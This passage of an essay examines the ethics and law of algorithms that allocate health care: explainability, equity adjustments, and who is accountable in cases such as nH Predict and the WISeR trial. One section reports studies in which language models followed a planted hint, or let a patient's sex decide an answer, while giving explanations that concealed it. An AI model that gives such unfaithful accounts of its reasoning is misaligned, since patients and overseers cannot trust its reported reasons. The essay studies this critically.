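Daniels and Sabin partly answer this by saying that general requirements of justice, such as non-discrimination, also constrain these decisions. But a hospital cannot tell whether it has met the non-discrimination requirement until somebody measures the rule's effects. Heinrichs would therefore add measurement to the relevance condition, so that a hospital finds out what the rule does to different groups before asking whether people could accept its reasons.

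A hospital can use algorithms to compare possible rules by running each on the same past patients and seeing who would have received care. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues propose also measuring recourse, which is what a person would have to do to reverse a score and how much effort that would take. They call a model fair to groups if the average effort is the same in each group. Patients with a low score because of smoking can try to quit, however difficult that is, but they can do nothing about a score that is low because of their age.

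Heinrichs overstates the case by suggesting that the racial gap in care management would probably have gone unnoticed if hospitals had not used a cost model. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing patients' bills with their illnesses, and both were in the hospital's records anyway. A program's practical advantage over a committee is that researchers can rerun it on thousands of patients. They still need a record of who lives alone, and they have to decide which gaps to look for. Heinrichs admits that people have often designed such measures without involving the groups concerned. He also accepts that measurement cannot show which gaps are unjust. If patients who live alone do gain less from the course, a utilitarian would leave the 70% and 50% as they are.

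### Does accuracy matter more than explanation?

A hospital can publish its rule and measure the rule's effects but still be unable to say why Maya's predicted gain was low. Some models, called opaque models or black boxes, combine so many facts in such complicated ways that even their designers cannot trace how the model reached a particular score.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should mostly accept opaque models if they are accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked just as well. Insisting on a simpler, less accurate model would lead to missed diagnoses. London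 proposed that regulators test each model carefully and restrict it to the task on which it had proved accurate.

Rueda and colleagues reply that allocating organs is different from treating one patient. A person passed over for a liver may die as a result, and is entitled to ask why. With an opaque model, nobody can rule out that home address or ethnicity affected the ranking through some combination of medical facts. Opacity also makes it harder to trace who was responsible for a bad decision.

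Maya's case does differ from that of someone who takes lithium, who has agreed to the drug, can see whether it helps and can stop. Maya did not agree to be ranked 61st and cannot find out how she would have done on the course. But accuracy matters to identifiable people too. If an opaque model would save 90 of every 100 recipients and a transparent one 87, three more of every 100 recipients would die under the transparent model. Their families would also want a reason, and being able to explain the decision to the other patients is not a very good reason.

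A well-known pneumonia model shows what London's approach can miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients, because doctors had been sending those with asthma straight to intensive care. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. This is right, but somebody has to notice the problem before a hospital uses the model that way. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed it, but a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score would have been suspicious at once.

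Rueda and colleagues do not reject opaque models altogether. They are more willing to use one for prioritising, where everybody eventually gets the resource, than for rationing, where some people never do. They also report evidence that is inconvenient for their position. In research by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, people valued explanations but tended to give them up for accuracy when the model allocated scarce treatment. Most members of two citizens' juries made the same choice for kidney transplants, though not for criminal justice. These preferences make it hard to claim that the public demands explanations even when this means less accuracy, but they don't settle what a hospital owes a patient who is denied treatment.

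A hospital often doesn't have to choose between an accurate model and an explainable one, because some models are both. It should therefore check how much accuracy it would lose by using a simpler model.

### What a published formula explains

A patient may learn little from a formula such as the British liver score. Rueda and colleagues think its 28 inputs already make it harder to explain than the older American severity score, which used three blood measurements. Specialists can still work out how much each input counts, but few patients could. Few could follow the one-line kidney equation either, which raises creatinine to fractional powers.

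The explanations that mattered most in these cases were short. A young liver patient needed to know that the score counts only five years of survival, and a Black kidney patient needed to know that the laboratory had multiplied the result by 1.159. Neither had to understand the rest of the formula. The advantage of a fixed, published formula is that an expert acting for patients can find such an explanation in it and prove it true.

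A hospital with an opaque model can still explain a lot. Rueda and colleagues distinguish technical explanations of how a model works from institutional ones, which cover why the hospital adopted the model, what it did to prevent bias and which ethical criteria it follows. Maya could learn that there were only 50 places, that the hospital gave them to the people it expected to gain most, and how accurate the model had been for patients like her. These are good reasons for the rule, but to appeal, she also needs to know what lowered her score.

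### How reliable are explanations of complex models?

Software can list the facts behind a score. One common method, SHAP, averages each fact's effect on the score over every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose the model's average score is 50. Its score is 46 given only Maya's age, 44 given only that she lives alone, and 36 given both. Age lowers the score by 4 when added first and by 8 when added second, so its share is the average, −6. Living alone lowers it by 6 or 10, so its share is −8. The two shares add up to −14, the full drop from 50 to 36.

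That answer does not tell Maya how much a correction would change her score. Removing the fact that she lives alone would raise it by 10, not 8. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that such lists show which facts mattered to the output, but not why. Doctors supply the reason themselves and may find the list more reassuring than they should.

The figures can also depend on the method. *Explainability in action* confirms that SHAP's figures add up exactly for models built from decision trees, a common family. Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one patient. In the same tests, that formula matched the model's decision 92% to 98% of the time on three health datasets, but only 54% of the time on a fourth, about diabetic eye disease. When *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes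 prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and a third method, the highest correlation between any two was 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The methods measure different things, so the low correlation does not prove any of them wrong, but a patient given one list of reasons would not know that another method might have produced a very different one.

Even a single explanation method can be unstable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and refused loan applicant, and the reasons varied substantially even though the refusal was a high-confidence prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different kinds of models can make the same predictions but attribute them to different facts. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can still make doctors who work with AI more accurate. That may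 be true for a doctor who can also examine the patient, but Maya has only the list.

Large language models explain their answers in ordinary prose, which makes the explanations easier to follow but not necessarily truer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. When the part of a question that a reasoning step relied on was deleted, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models, and only 23.3% of the medical concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed.

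These figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are. If five findings all point to pneumonia, deleting one should not change the diagnosis. Correct answers may also have had more evidence behind them than wrong ones, which could explain why removing a concept changed them less often in the second study (21% against 40%). Bolla and colleagues instead take this difference as a sign of shortcuts.

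Afolabi and colleagues' other test is more worrying, because the models' explanations often left out something that had clearly decided the answer. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Two of them almost never mentioned the hint, and the third mentioned it about half the time.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for the other side. They reasoned that a good explanation should help an outsider predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their measure is

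(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including heart disease and diabetes, a model's explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors that other models made when predicting its answers. Raising accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, removes a fifth of the errors. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five of the predicting models. In one imaginary road accident, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A patient given an explanation like the first would not know that sex had affected the decision.

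A hospital need not rely on a model's own explanations, though newer models may produce better ones. The hospital can correct one fact in Maya's record, run the tool again and tell her the new rank. With a language model it would have to do this many times, because answers vary between runs. Maya would then know whether the fact was worth appealing about, though not why it matters.

### Can an equity adjustment survive publicity?

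Heinrichs describes an American kidney policy that aimed to gain as many quality-adjusted life-years as possible from each organ. Kidneys last longer when the donor's and recipient's tissues match closely. Most donors were white and tissue types differ between populations, so patients of colour received fewer transplants. A reformed policy, which like the original did not use race, gave less weight to matching. This moved kidneys towards those patients but gave up some years of life.

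A network that published the formula with its new weights but described the change as a simplification would be concealing the reason for it. This would fail the publicity condition, which covers reasons as well as rules. Daniels writes, "There must be no secrets where justice is involved".

The stroke hospital faces the same choice if it wants to add five points for patients who live alone. If it announces the points, people who narrowly miss a place will learn why, and they may campaign until the hospital drops the points. If it adds them to the model secretly, the patients it wants to help will probably get their places. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a small or unpopular group may lose every open argument, however strong its claim.

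Secrecy has worse effects over time, though. Patients who move down the list cannot appeal against an adjustment they don't know about. Patients the adjustment is meant to help cannot check that it works, or object when a software update removes it. Another hospital could secretly lower their scores. Opaque models make adjustments easier to hide, because one made during training may not appear as a separate figure, such as 1.159, that anyone could publish. A hospital that wants to be open should leave the prediction unchanged and add the five points afterwards, where people can see them.

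The adjustment could be just even if the public opposed it. The relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people could accept, not majority approval of the result, so a hospital can keep an unpopular adjustment after explaining it and hearing objections. But hospitals depend on public support, so they will have to drop some justified adjustments.

Pak-Hang Wong, whose proposal Heinrichs adopts, wants the public to be told in plain language which groups an algorithm affects and how. A hospital that did this would also have to defend its existing rule, which gives places to 70% of patients with family at home and 50% of those without. People would then compare two rules with known effects, instead of asking why one group should get extra points.

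The order to restore Black patients' waiting time for kidneys, which most public comments supported, shows that an openly stated adjustment can survive public scrutiny. The transplant network could justify its adjustment more easily than the stroke hospital can, because it could point to a particular equation and the date on which that equation had deprived a patient of waiting time. Extra points for living alone or in a poor area rest on a more general claim about disadvantage, which more people are likely to dispute.

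## Who answers when a model wrongly denies care?

Even with a published rule, a clear explanation and a right of appeal, a patient may find that nobody has to correct a mistake. Suppose a model predicts that an elderly woman will need 14 days of rehabilitation after a broken hip, and her insurer stops paying on day 14. She still cannot climb her stairs, and when she falls a week later, each party involved can blame another.

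| Party | What it controlled | What it can say |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The target, the data and the program | We predicted an average stay. The insurer chose to stop paying. |
| Insurer | Which model to buy and how closely staff follow it | A doctor approved the refusal. |
| Reviewing doctor | The signature | I followed the insurer's guideline. |
| Rehabilitation clinic | The discharge | We could not keep her without payment. |
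| Regulator | The rules | We required a doctor to decide, and one did. |

All five statements may be true. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems responsible.

Chin and colleagues want individuals and organisations to accept responsibility for what health algorithms do, and want the governments and companies that use them to give patients prompt redress. But they make developers, health care institutions, users and regulators all responsible for keeping an algorithm transparent, so the woman with the broken hip cannot tell from their paper whom to write to.

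The best candidate is whoever refused the care, here the insurer. It chose the model, has a contract with the patient, and can try to recover its losses from the developer. This rule is harder on a small hospital that buys a program it cannot inspect. The hospital could still answer to its patients if its contract made the developer pay for faults that only the developer could have found.

### A policy that was "silent"

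Patients in the United States have sued over the kidney equation, whose multiplier could make Black patients wait longer for a transplant. By October 2024 they had filed at least ten lawsuits against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that administers the transplant network, according to a Reuters count cited in Robinson's *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (2024). One suit also names a hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. In February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether that suit could go ahead on behalf of thousands of patients nationwide, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

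In September 2026 UNOS asked a court to release it from a proposed class action that accuses it of encouraging hospitals to use the race-based adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports UNOS's argument that the network's policy was "silent" on how the scores were calculated.

The argument has some force, because setting a cut-off of 20 is different from telling a laboratory how to calculate the number, and the laboratories would have used the same equation if there had been no waiting list. But the same blood test could put a Black patient above or below 20, depending on whether the laboratory applied the multiplier. By accepting either score, the network let the laboratory decide when the patient's waiting time began. The network forbade race-based equations in 2022, which shows that it had the power to prevent the harm, though a court may still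 find that it had no legal duty to do so earlier.

The network ordered the lost time restored but again left the work to others, this time the transplant programmes. If a programme searched badly for a patient's old result, the patient could blame the programme, and the programme could blame the laboratory that had lost the result.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

It was clearer whom to sue in Arkansas, because the state itself used the algorithm. Its Medicaid programme pays for aides who help disabled people to wash, eat and move about at home. Until 2016 a nurse judged how many hours of help each person needed. The state then began using an algorithm that used about 60 answers from a long questionnaire to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher's 2018 report for The Verge, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman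 with cerebral palsy whose allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

The state reasonably wanted to keep people with the same needs from getting different hours of care depending on which nurse visited them. A fixed formula treats the same answers the same way, but it also repeats any mistake in every case it affects. While Legal Aid of Arkansas was suing the state, it emerged that the software did not account properly for diabetes. A separate coding error for cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The people affected could hardly have found these faults themselves, since even the nurse who visited them could not explain the result.

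The courts ruled on procedure. In 2016 a federal judge held that the state's letters did not adequately explain why it was cutting people's hours. A state judge then stopped the department from using the algorithm on the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. In 2018 the state judge struck down the method altogether because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change and a chance to comment. Arkansas moved to a different assessment in 2019.

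The state had failed Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition. No court decided how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy should receive, or whether the cuts fell more heavily on some groups than on others. A state that explained the same cuts clearly and held a proper consultation could have satisfied both rulings.

### nH Predict: what patients allege and what courts have found

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation under his Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to traditional Medicare. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), by a prominent critic of American insurers. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates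 how much care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

Most of the claims people repeat about this case are still allegations. The table draws on the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota and on later filings.

| Issue | Patients allege | UnitedHealth's position | Court's decision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
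| Who decides on coverage? | The program replaced doctors, and staff who departed from it risked dismissal | Medical directors decide | None; left for later in the case |
| Were the refusals wrong? | Over 90% are reversed on appeal | Denies it | None |
| Do appeals work? | A new refusal follows each success, and the company pays the few claims that get far enough to reach a court | Denies it | If the allegations are true, finishing the appeals would be futile, so the patients could sue without doing so |
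| Has the patient sued the right party? | Yes | The claims belong against the government | The company can be sued |

UnitedHealth has preserved the argument in the last row for later use. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), seven months after the ruling, it still maintained that the patients had sued the wrong party.

The patients made seven claims under state law, and the judge dismissed five because federal Medicare law overrides state law on these plans. The remaining two concern the contract. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions about members' care, so the question is whether the company kept that promise. If the evidence shows that a doctor made each decision, the company could win even if the predictions were poor. The case will also not test whether the program treated groups equally.

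The company's account of its use of nH Predict has become clearer. The 2025 ruling records the company as denying any use of the program. By the time of the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), it said that it had not used the program before July 2019, does not use it in rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, and does not use it to make coverage decisions. Under that position, the program could still inform decisions in skilled nursing facilities without formally making them.

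Managers can turn an algorithm's guidance into a rule by holding staff to it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by STAT, a health news site, that internal documents set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average, staff could still give one patient extra days, but only by sending another home early. Evidence about such targets is directly relevant to who was deciding, and the March 2026 order requires the company to hand over performance and pay records for its care coordinators and medical directors.

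The same order covers documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and what the company's internal AI Review Board said about it. The company may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the program. That division seems sensible for a dispute about who decided. But someone trying to show that the program underestimates the needs of people who live alone would want the withheld material.

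The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the program. This is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it does not separate the program's effect from that of new managers or stricter policies introduced at the same time.

In its latest substantive ruling, the *Scheduling Order* of 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, under which courts generally will not second-guess a price that a regulator has accepted. The patients had objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. The defence matters because they say the company's conduct made them overpay for their insurance, a theory the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) traces back to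 their first complaint. The court also gave the patients until 14 October to name their expert witnesses.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, pleads that patients or third parties were wholly or partly at fault for any injuries. Lawyers routinely plead such defences to keep the right to use them later, so the company may not argue this at trial. Nearly three years after the first complaint, nobody had ruled on whether any of the refusals was wrong, and no court had allowed the case to proceed for a whole class of patients. The last entry on the list of filings kept by Georgetown Law is a scheduling order of 18 September.

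### Why 90% is not an error rate

Potter explains that the "90% error rate" often reported for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 refusals untested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the untested refusals may be far below 90%, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether it is 5% or 50%.

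Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers have the same gap. In 2023 they refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. Appeals corrected roughly 310,000 refusals, but about 2.8 million were never appealed. If only a quarter of those were wrong, there were more than twice as many uncorrected errors as corrected ones.

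A right of appeal also helps some patients more than others. An 80-year-old whose daughter can spend days on the phone has a better chance of overturning a denial than one who lives alone, even if the model made the same mistake about both. Counting reversals by age, income or race would miss this because it leaves out people who never appealed.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. Potter puts it at under 400,000 reviews a year, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a trial called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to help review requests for selected services. The trial covers services provided from 15 January, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. KFF's *Examining the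 Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* lists the six states taking part: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

Each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, so the same request could succeed in one state and fail in another. CMS promised that licensed clinicians would make the final decision on every refusal. But Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reported that neither CMS nor Humata, one of the companies, would disclose the logic of Humata's algorithm or the financial incentives the company had negotiated. The incentives matter at least as much as the code, because if a company earns a share of what its refusals save, it earns as much from a wrong refusal that nobody challenges as from a correct one.

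Challenging a refusal is also risky. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that an appeal is possible only after the doctor or clinic has provided the service and submitted a claim. They must therefore provide care without knowing who will pay for it. A large hospital might take that risk, but a small practice may tell the patient to go without. The firm also notes that earlier Medicare audits, whose auditors earned contingency fees, led to so many refusals that appeals backed up.

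In early results from Texas, companies approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that failed the first check. This suggests that they actually assessed the requests, since they would have changed very little if they had merely signed what the program produced. It also means that the first check held up many requests that a physician thought acceptable. The figures cover a short period in one state, and they do not show whether the remaining 16% should have been refused.

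Hospitals told Congress in the spring that patients were waiting longer for care under the trial, according to BHM's *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*. Hospitals have an interest in reporting delays because slow approvals lose them money, but delays are to be expected when physicians have to step in and approve more than half of the requests that initially fail.

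In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, KFF expects the trial to have a modest effect in its first year because relatively few people use the services it covers. Most of the spending is on skin substitutes, whose cost has risen largely because of their price, which refusing unnecessary treatments does not lower. The trial may not last. Opponents sued in March 2026, a determination by Congress's audit office has exposed the trial to possible repeal, and a bill introduced in December 2025 would ban it.

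### What the law requires

Several laws now apply to models that help to decide who gets care. They differ in whom they bind and in what they test.

| Law | Who must do what | Who can complain | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557 rule on patient care decision support tools | Hospitals, insurers and others that take federal health money must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination | Patients, to the federal health department's civil rights office or in court | Mainly equality of treatment |
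| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Insurers under state regulation must have a licensed clinician make any refusal based on medical need | Members, to the insurer and then the state regulator | Mainly who decides |
| EU AI Act, for emergency triage and eligibility for public health services | Developers must manage risks and check their data for bias; users must monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it | Anyone, to a national authority; people affected by a decision can also ask the user to explain it | Mainly whether developers and users followed a careful process |

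The American rule dates from 2024, and its duties to look for risky tools and reduce the risk began on 1 May 2025. It covers simple formulas as well as AI, so a hospital using a race-based kidney equation would have to examine it. But searching for suspicious inputs can miss a biased tool. The care-management score that ranked sicker Black patients below white ones used age and sex but not race, so a hospital that listed its inputs would have found nothing pointing to the racial bias. The general ban on discrimination still applied to such a score, but a breach is harder to prove when nobody intended the effect, and in April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

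California's law took effect on 1 January 2025, and Arizona has required a medical director to review refusals individually since July 2026. California also requires insurers to apply such tools "fairly and equitably", but does not define what result would count as equitable. These laws probably would not have helped the patients suing UnitedHealth, three of whom lived in California, because the federal law that defeated five of their claims also overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, separate federal rules for those plans have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a suitable clinician review any refusal made on medical grounds.

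The European duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date. The right to an explanation could matter a great deal to patients because they can claim it from the hospital or public body that used the system, whoever built it. This comes close to making a single party answerable to the patient.

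None of the three limits how far a model's effects may differ between groups or requires the model to narrow a gap in health. A hospital whose triage program is equally accurate for everyone could comply with all of them while the poorest patients in its area continued to die younger. Legislators may be right to leave that to health policy, because a court would struggle to decide how much narrowing is enough. But equity then depends almost entirely on what hospitals and insurers choose to do.

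### Do human review and audits work?

Most of these rules rely on a person checking the machine. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how well that works in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by asking 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by about 3 percentage points. A deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11 points, even though the clinicians had the evidence in front of them. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the drop.

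An insurer's reviewers may also be short of time. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that a system at Cigna let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, doctors decided those claims only in a legal sense. In a milder example, doctors in the care-management programme could overrule the score but enrolled hardly more Black patients than the score alone would have. The Texas physicians changed 58% of the decisions they reviewed. They differ from the other reviewers in several ways, so it would be rash to name one cause. But a regulator could at least ask every insurer to report how often its reviewers disagree with the program, and to explain any rate near zero.

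Audits can work well when the auditor has full records and the manufacturer cooperates, as happened with the care-management score, but a legal duty to audit does not guarantee a similar result. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, but the law let employers decide whether it applied to them, so outsiders could not tell who was breaking it.

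InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* reports that American insurers have had to publish figures on prior authorisation since 31 March 2026, and that the share of refusals overturned varies nearly twofold between insurers. An insurer with a high overturn rate might be refusing too many requests, or it might be more willing to admit mistakes.

A regulator could estimate how often an insurer wrongly refuses care by asking independent clinicians to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the error rate among these refusals to within about 5 percentage points. To estimate the rate for each group of patients with the same precision, the clinicians would need to review about 400 refusals per group. This would cost little compared with the millions of reviews that insurers already carry out.
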